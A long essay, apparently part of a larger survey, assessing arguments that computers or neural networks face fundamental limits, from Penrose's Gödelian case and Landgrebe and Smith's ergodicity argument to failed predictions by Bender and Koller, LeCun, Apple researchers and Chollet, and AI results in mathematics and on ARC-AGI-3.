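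*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a better argument, which most commentators missed. Suppose a mathematician learns that a program F captures all her reasoning. She is sure that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound. She then concludes that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is also sound, and that its Gödel sentence is therefore true. But because she is F and knows it, she can only reach conclusions that F′ can prove, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that a program captures her reasoning.

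Chalmers argues that the problem is the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, because this certainty leads to a contradiction even when no program is involved. Suppose she thinks about the statement "I will never be certain of this statement." If she became certain of it, it would be false, and she would be certain of a falsehood. She is certain that this never happens to her, so she is certain that she will never be certain of the statement. But that is what the statement claims, so she is now certain of it and has contradicted herself. This reasoning doesn't depend on how her mind works, so an immaterial soul with the same certainty would have the same problem. The mathematician may well be sound, but she can't be sure of it in the way Penrose's argument requires.

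Penrose answers such critics by distinguishing ordinary mistakes, which mathematicians can correct, from truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this too vague. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Until then, the mathematicians who accepted it presumably felt much the same about it as about correct proofs.

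Feferman criticized Penrose's argument even though he shared its conclusion. He thought a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, partly because he believed mathematicians find proofs by insight and not by mechanical search. That opinion is harder to hold now that AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But Feferman wrote that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his view. He also found a string of technical errors in Penrose's account of Gödel's theorems, though he didn't think they were enough to refute the argument by themselves.

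Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no person or machine could ever solve. He seems to have hoped that people could solve every such problem, but his theorem does not rule out the second possibility. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) also concludes that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

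### When the average misleads

Landgrebe and Smith argue, without relying on Gödel, that no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence. They divide the world into "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems, which change their own make-up, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. They count people, and nearly everything people have to deal with, as complex systems. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. According to the publisher, the 2025 edition of their book makes the same core argument as the first.

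The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at very many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll once will both get an average close to 3.5.

The physicist Ole Peters gives an example of a process that isn't ergodic. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin flip determines whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps going wins only about half the rounds. One win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so she loses about 5% a round.

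| Rounds played | Average wealth, starting from £100 | Wealth after equal numbers of wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

The averages are so high because a few very lucky players become enormously rich. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. Someone who looked at the crowd's average and decided to play for a long time would probably go broke.

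### From the gamble to a limit on learning

According to learning theory, a network that makes few errors in training will also make few on future examples, provided that they come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human intelligence. They say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always meet some situations that its training data didn't represent, and a low error rate in training therefore provides "no guarantee as to future performance".

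The gamble, however, is easy to learn. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and the odds, and use them to calculate a player's chances over any number of rounds. A model that had learned the multipliers would keep working indefinitely, whereas one that had learned typical amounts in pounds would soon be useless, since most players end up with sums far smaller than any in the early records. So a non-ergodic process can still have features that stay the same, and learning succeeds if the model finds them.

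Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their argument that the mind is impossible to model therefore depends on the claim that human behaviour and its surroundings have too few lasting patterns for a machine to learn from, rather than on non-ergodicity. Some patterns certainly do last, such as grammar, arithmetic, the way objects fall and most people's dislike of being lied to. Whether there are enough of them is an empirical question, which the definition of ergodicity can't settle.

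A system can also lose a guarantee without failing. Suppose it handles 99% of familiar situations correctly, and 5% of the situations it meets in use are new. Even if it got every new one wrong, it would still be right about 94% of the time, and learning theory gives no reason to think it would get them all wrong. A sceptic could fairly reply that long tasks are riskier. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of bringing a new situation, there is a 64% chance of meeting at least one. People have to test a particular system to find out how it handles new situations.

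A brain also has only the past to draw on, through its genes, which past environments shaped, and its own experience. Landgrebe and Smith agree that it nevertheless responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So the past, used in the right way, is sometimes a good enough guide to a changing world. They believe that only a living system can use it in that way, but the mismatch between training and deployment doesn't show this, since brains face it too.

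The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the first edition of the book, raises a related difficulty about what "coping" means. People don't cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes by predicting them precisely. They rely on rough and often wrong expectations, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. Computers can use such approximations too, and if coping requires something better, people don't cope either.

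### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

In the second half of their argument, Landgrebe and Smith claim that the brain is too complex for anyone to model. William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, doubts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that anyone needs to model it. He says that AI researchers want something that does what a brain does, which it may do in a different way. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked in 1977 that people could fly even though they still didn't understand feathers.

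Rapaport also notes that saying we "cannot" model complex systems mathematically could mean either that nobody currently knows how or that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith assert that it is impossible, and they cite as a precedent the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

That proof is short. Suppose someone had such a program. She could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only many examples of things that existing mathematics can't do and the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that a sufficiently large advance is impossible. Smith told the University at Buffalo in 2022 that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant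 than the invention of calculus. That may well be true, but calculus was invented even though people who lived before it could not have imagined it.

Simon also distinguishes copying one particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes do. Similarly, the complexity of the brain may prevent anyone from making a copy of a particular person that would go on to make the same choices. That complexity would not prevent someone from building a new mind as capable as a person.

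Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded a perfect copy. They say that nobody can model, at any level of accuracy, even a parrot that meets a new situation and masters it immediately. This reply is better than Rapaport's ladder makes it seem, because nobody knows how the parrot does it. But engineers can train a network without knowing how it will do its job. Landgrebe and Smith count trained networks as "implicit models" and expect these to fall short as well. That expectation is a forecast about what training can achieve, so its strength depends on the evidence for it.

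### Is physics computable?

Some defenders of AI think they can refute all of these arguments with physics. The Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by mechanically following rules, but it doesn't cover physical systems. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. Against Landgrebe and Smith, these defenders argue that the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it as accurately as anyone likes.

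They have three replies. The first is that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics, which is correct. Physicists do not have a complete theory of nature, and a future theory might include processes that no computer can simulate.

Their second reply is that a simulation would need the equations for a particular brain and the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles and of its surroundings, with which it constantly exchanges energy. Nobody could measure all this. Storing even one byte for each particle would take 100 trillion one-terabyte drives. But a simulation might not need so much detail. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and if the important information is in those connections, a useful description could be about a trillion times smaller. Neuroscientists don't know whether that much detail is enough.

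In this reply, Landgrebe and Smith also write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the necessary models. If so, they accept that a program that thinks as a person does could exist, and deny only that anyone could find it. That is a limit on learning and engineering, similar to the one that van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove, and it is much less final than "mathematically impossible" sounds. Measuring a brain is also not the only way to find such a program, since evolution produced the brain without anyone measuring anything.

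Lastly, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system. But a living brain doesn't predict an open environment either. A simulation that was as good as a person at holding a job, raising a family and getting out of trouble would be generally intelligent by any definition, even if it forecast the stock market badly.

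Much of Landgrebe and Smith's October essay is about the tests that companies use to show progress. For example, OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such tests overstate what models can do, but they concede that it would be a mistake to treat this as support for their own thesis, since a flawed test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. They also make a testable prediction that machines will fail on problems unlike anything in their training data, provided that testers keep renewing the problems.

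### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, is the best evidence that the laws of physics allow general intelligence. No argument from those laws can show that matter is incapable of thought, and Landgrebe and Smith, who describe themselves as strict materialists, do not try to show this.

Extending the argument from brains to computers requires another premise, that a computer can reproduce whatever makes the brain intelligent. There are decent reasons to believe this. Computers can approximate the known laws of physics very closely, although this sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. The brain is also warm, wet and noisy, so its abilities probably don't depend on details finer than the noise. Because of chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, a simulated person would soon start to make different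 choices from the original. But the simulation could still be just as intelligent, since sleeping slightly worse might also have changed the original person's choices.

If the premise is true, some program would be generally intelligent, and a transformer with suitable weights and enough room to write could imitate it.

That is true in principle but almost useless in practice. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections passed on just one signal a second, a model writing one token per signal at 100 tokens a second would need about 30,000 years to imitate one second of thought. A useful network would have to achieve the same abilities far more efficiently. The brain shows that nerve cells can do this, but not that transformers can, or that training would find a way.

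Penrose rejects the premise of the existence proof. Chalmers quotes him as holding that physical action in the brain produces awareness but that no computer can properly simulate this action. Known physics doesn't seem to contain anything that a computer can't simulate, so Penrose expects a new theory that does. He looks for the relevant effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, where he thinks quantum processes could influence thought.

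Few of Penrose's critics find this likely. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too hot and its proteins too floppy for delicate quantum effects to survive, and noted that Penrose accepts that nerve cells fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way. McDermott thinks the theory's plausibility depends entirely on the Gödelian argument, so anyone who rejects that argument has little reason to look for new physics in nerve cells. Still, a complete theory of physics could include something that no computer can simulate, and then the existence proof would not apply to computers.

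Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence. Some philosophers hold that a computer could simulate everything the brain does without experiencing anything. Even if they are right, such a computer could do all the intellectual work a person can.

### How much would these arguments close off?

If any of these arguments were sound, it would rule out general intelligence in symbolic programs and in the brain-like learning method that Byrnes expects, as well as in today's neural networks.

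Even if Penrose is right that the brain exploits unknown physics, engineers might one day build a device that exploits it too, though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Simon mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living nerve cells that researchers grow and can program. If brains can do something that computers can't, it's hard to see why organoids could never do it.

The arguments also set a very high standard for machines. Lucas allowed that a machine might be better than a human mind in nearly every respect and still have its one weakness. Landgrebe and Smith cite machines' failure to understand a pun as evidence that computers won't master language, but Rapaport remarks that a machine with that failing might still "rule the world". Simon praises Landgrebe and Smith's book and agrees with them that current systems have limits, but he ends his review with "I am still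 afraid", in reply to the book's subtitle, "Artificial Intelligence without Fear".

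## How have the limits inferred from the failures of real systems held up?

The boldest predictions about what networks would never do have mostly failed, some within months, but parts of the reasoning behind them have held up well. Many arguments for a ceiling, including several especially influential ones, start from an observed failure rather than a theorem. Someone notices that a system gets something wrong, explains why every similar system must get it wrong too, and predicts what will stay out of reach. Unlike the arguments from logic and physics, these arguments lead to predictions that anyone can check a few years later.

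### Meaning from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's intent, which is always about something outside language. The training data contain the expressions but not the intents, so a network has nothing from which to learn that relation.

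In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. But when the woman on the other island describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus has never seen rope or a coconut and can only send back "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to say.

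Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also gave it "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

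OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, about six weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. With a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

The prediction failed because the argument overlooked that a finite rule can produce infinitely many replies. Bender and Koller wrote that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to talk about. But a table of one-digit sums and a method for carrying, for example, are enough for every addition, and a network that has to predict text full of sums does better if it finds the rule.

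Text can also reveal the structure of whatever produced it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. From the numbers inside the network, they could work out which squares held black or white discs, although the training data never showed the board. When they altered those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

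None of this refutes the claim about meaning itself. By Bender and Koller's definition, a program that adds perfectly may still not know what three coconuts are. They also considered a case that seemed to contradict them, a system that learned to translate accurately without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. They wrote that if such a system appeared, it would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. If the claim is compatible with any success in this way, we can infer little from it about what machines will be able to do.

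Bender and Koller also limited their claim from the start, accepting that a model might learn meaning if its data included photographs, people's reactions or tests that specify what a program should output. Companies now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the argument doesn't cover most current systems. Bender and Koller recommended those additions, though GPT-3 got further without them than they thought possible.

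### Errors that add up

In March 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, told an audience in New York that language models of the usual kind were "doomed". His argument assumed that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, that these mistakes are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. An answer of n tokens is then acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun said that only a major redesign could fix this.

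The same formula applies to the steps of a long task. With an error rate of 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. But people make mistakes too, and they finish long projects by noticing and correcting them. If a system catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong for good:

| Steps | Success with no corrections | Success if the system repairs 99% of errors |
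|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% |

So correction doesn't abolish the exponential. It makes the feasible task 100 times longer, and a still longer task needs better correction.

Measurements of real systems support LeCun's formula better than his conclusion. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour, and 80% of the time on tasks that took about 15 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of the task. If the risk were constant, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half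 the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet they were about a quarter as long.

But the risk itself kept falling. METR found that the length of tasks that models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2025 it estimated this length at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. If the risk is constant throughout a task, a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete an eight-hour task in about 0.4% of attempts, while one that completes 14.5-hour tasks half the time would complete it in 68%.

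Mistakes aren't independent either, and at first this made the problem worse than LeCun had assumed. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to make mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering.

LeCun has not changed his mind. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data, and use the predictions to plan. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. But his world models are also neural networks, and he believes that machines will one day be more intelligent than people, so his views don't support the claim that neural networks as a whole have hit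 a limit.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that models trained to reason at length fail completely once a puzzle becomes complicated enough. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying pairs of characters across a river in a small boat.

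The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles, but they did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely on hard puzzles. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made hardly any difference. The paper suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

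LeCun's formula would predict part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake. It will solve 88% of towers with seven disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, that looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is just as accurate on each move. The formula doesn't explain the paper's most interesting finding, that the models gave up early.

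Alex Lawsen published a reply within days. It began as a joke, listed Claude Opus as an author and contained errors, but two of its points were serious. Lawsen argued that the longest solutions approached the models' output limits, and that a model could solve puzzles with much larger towers if asked for a short program to print the moves. He also noted that some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, and that Apple had counted the models' answers to these as failures.

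A team in Madrid repeated the experiments, and the results partly supported each side. When the team used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But the models still failed on towers of about eight disks, even when the team let them solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so output limits didn't fully explain the failures.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked for one move at a time, and the model answered repeatedly until one answer was ahead of the others by a set number of votes. If, for example, each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that a wrong answer gets four votes ahead before the right one does is at most about (1/99)⁴, or one in 96 million. At that rate, a solution of a million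 moves is entirely correct about 99% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues told the model which strategy to use, so they tested whether it could carry out a plan, not invent one. But carrying out a known method was one of the things the models Apple tested had failed at. The limit applied to one model writing one long answer, and running the model inside a simple program removed it.

### Learning on the job

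A language model that has helped an accountant for a year usually has the same weights as on its first day. Companies could keep training it as it works, but new training tends to damage old abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it quickly forgot how to add one. Some critics conclude that a network can never learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

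Neural networks need far more language data than children do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who estimates that toddlers need 10 to 30 million words before they speak in sentences. Frank says that GPT-2, trained on 30 million words, becomes "a nonsense generator". The article, published in *MIT Technology Review*, relies on interviews with researchers rather than a new experiment, but the gap is real. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half a million times the upper end of Frank's range.

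If fixed weights prevented learning on the job, models should do badly in any environment whose rules they have to discover. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that a non-profit released in March 2026, tests this. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

At first the models did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, but it got low scores, which puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to memory. When the developers let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense older text instead of losing it, its score tripled. It completed all six levels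 of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

By September, the problem had largely gone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the newer model's score as 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning as well. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for later models:

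| Model | Score with its own notes only | Score with its reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with notes only, at 81.2%.

The weights stayed fixed throughout. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose learning is easy to follow. It tests each guess about a game's rules by trying a few actions at a time. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and scripts worth reusing in ordinary files, which it consults when its context window fills up and it has to start afresh. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card for nine hours.

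The critics' prediction was therefore wrong for tasks that last hours, but it may be right for jobs that last years. Much of what an experienced nurse or negotiator knows would be hard to write in a file, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that kind of knowledge.

Their point about data has held up better, but it shows that networks learn inefficiently, not that there is a limit to what they can learn. Networks can still learn well where text is plentiful, as it is for programming, so the inefficiency matters most for skills that few people have recorded. The amount of data a network needs also isn't fixed. In a 2023 competition, the best network trained on only 100 million words did about as well on a test of English grammar as a model trained on two trillion tokens. Faisal mentions another small network, with 76 million weights and no earlier training on other material, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2,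 an earlier set of visual puzzles.

### Chollet and the tests of novelty

François Chollet devised the first ARC test in 2019 because he thought AI researchers were confusing skill with intelligence. A system can acquire almost any skill with enough practice, so he proposed measuring how efficiently it picks up new ones. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

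In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, by drawing everyone into work on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. Chollet had good evidence in 2024. Models had become thousands of times larger since 2019, but GPT-4o still scored only about 5% on his test. He argued that models would need to adapt to each new problem while working on it, and that memorised patterns would not be enough for this.

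Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the test's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet immediately called this an important advance. He said that o3 searches through possible chains of thought for one that fits the puzzle, and so adapts in the way he had said was necessary. He could fairly claim some success, since GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without o3's additional training, scored about 10%. But o3 was still a language model, so the research he had called a detour led to the solution.

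AI systems have also been beating his tests sooner. The first lasted about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months against a model that kept its reasoning. On the second test, Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 competition with a score of 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. It ran offline on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

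Chollet set the endpoint for his tests in advance, though each new version may look like moving the goalposts. In December 2024 he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can still design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which he co-founded, said the tests aim to measure the remaining gap. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, and according to Faisal the new test will be about inventing ideas rather than applying known ones. If most people can't pass that test either, a machine's failure on it won't show that the machine falls short of the human level.

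### Original discovery

In 2026, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that AI will never do the most creative kind of science. He thinks human intelligence resides in groups. English speakers shape their language collectively, and scientists in a new field likewise develop their own language as they work together and argue about their findings. A language model learns that language from what the group has already written, so Collins expects it to help little while the group is still deciding what to talk about.

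Collins contrasts this with work in a closed space, where everyone agrees on what the objects are and what counts as a result. In the 1980s a program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its programmers had given it clean data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. Collins counts chess, protein folding and mathematical problems as closed spaces, and he accepts that computers can make new discoveries in them, including some that people never could.

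A test of how much computers can do in mathematics came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%, using about three hours of ordinary computing time for each result. One of the papers concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width on either side of that line, and the paper ruled out every zero with real part above 7/8.

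Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the full hypothesis and released it on 20 November. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

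These results refute the old idea that a network can only return what people have put into it. According to Leech and colleagues, only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, so a brute-force search for a single example that breaks a conjecture would not explain most of them. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

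The originality of the proofs is harder to settle. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. The paper on the 7/8 bound describes its contribution more modestly, as a way of making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique from two recent papers in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. A standard of originality that excludes combining known techniques in unexpected places would also exclude most human mathematics.

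None of this contradicts Collins, because he had already put mathematics on the closed side. But it is hard to tell which side a field is on before a machine succeeds in it. He now describes molecular biology as exploring a domain of fixed objects, but biologists spent decades arguing about what a gene was. If a field is judged to have been closed whenever a machine does well in it, no result could disprove his claim. He could make it testable by naming a young field in which experts still disagree about basic terms and predicting what a machine will not contribute to it.

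One small piece of evidence counts against his view. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for the rules of each game while playing ARC-AGI-3 and used it to plan. This was a new language for an unfamiliar situation, but each game had fixed rules, and the model didn't have to persuade any other player to adopt the shorthand.

### Checking the answer

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, also bears on LeCun's argument. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error and no errors were corrected, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean's checker rejects faulty steps, so a model can retry each step until it is right, and errors don't accumulate.

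Few jobs come with such a checker. A manager who hires the wrong person may find out a year later, and a government may never learn whether another policy would have worked better. A checker helps in two ways. During training, a company can reward a model for answers that a program has confirmed, and when the model is working, it can discard its failures. OpenAI's model needed the second kind of help. It attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published results on 372, as Leech and colleagues note, while the other attempts used only computing time. Even among the published papers, OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. An adviser whose plans worked one time in ten would be much less useful if the client had to try every plan to find out which ones worked.

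The mathematical results therefore provide a lot of evidence about long chains of reasoning but almost none about other conjectures. They don't show that models can learn a job over several years, or learn from as little data as a child does, and they aren't relevant to whether a model means anything by its words. Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide the missing evidence, because a game also shows the player when a level is complete.

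Still, the lack of a checker should not be treated as a new fundamental limit, because nobody has shown that networks cannot do work that is hard to check. Their successes at such work are just the least impressive and the hardest to measure. People also learn such work from late and unreliable feedback, and they are often bad at it.

### Failed predictions and reworded claims

A prediction that a type of system cannot do a task has failed once a system of that type does it. "Three plus five" is one example. LeCun gave another in January 2022, when he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, and said that no language model would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By the end of that year, OpenAI's models were answering the question correctly. Even if they had read about his example,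 they would have learned the answer from text, which he had said was impossible.

Supporters reword a claim when they keep its conclusion but change what would count against it. For example, someone who said that a model can't add might say, after it adds, that it doesn't really understand addition. The new claim may be true, but it is a different claim, and the old one's implications for what machines will do don't carry over to it. By this standard, Bender and Koller's view of meaning isn't a rewording, since they distinguished meaning from performance in the original paper. In their sentence about arithmetic, they tried to draw a practical prediction from that view, and the attempt failed.

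Several critics made predictions that came true. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Marcus predicted that it would still make things up and make foolish mistakes, and that it would not be general intelligence. GPT-4 did make things up, and later models still do, though less often. Chollet was right that larger models would not solve his puzzles until they could adapt to each one. LeCun was right that small errors ruin long tasks when nothing corrects them.

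People on the other side have reworded their claims too. Around 2020, many of them expected that larger language models trained on more text would be enough to reach general intelligence. Progress since 2024 has depended heavily on training models to reason, letting them use tools and improving their memory. Some of those who had relied on size alone now call all of this "scaling".

The critics' most common mistake was to assume that a problem that looked fundamental would take major changes to fix. LeCun called for a major redesign, and Apple's researchers suspected a fundamental barrier, but the remedies that worked included counting votes, saving notes to a file and keeping the model's reasoning between moves.

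## How confident can anyone be that such a limitation exists?

Nobody can be certain that such a limitation exists. An argument that something is impossible justifies a probability of zero only if the argument contains no mistake, and some arguments that convinced most experts did contain one. Past mistakes give a rough idea of how much doubt to keep.

### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe, X, has a probability of one in a billion. That figure is P(X | sound), the probability of X if the report's argument is sound. The probability of X itself is

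P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

A reader might think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had instead called the catastrophe impossible, the first half would be zero, but the second half would still be one in a million.

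A mistake could also mean that the report overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that an estimate so close to zero can barely fall, so any noticeable correction for doubt must raise it. The correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. They also admit that their own reasoning could be wrong, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would have to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

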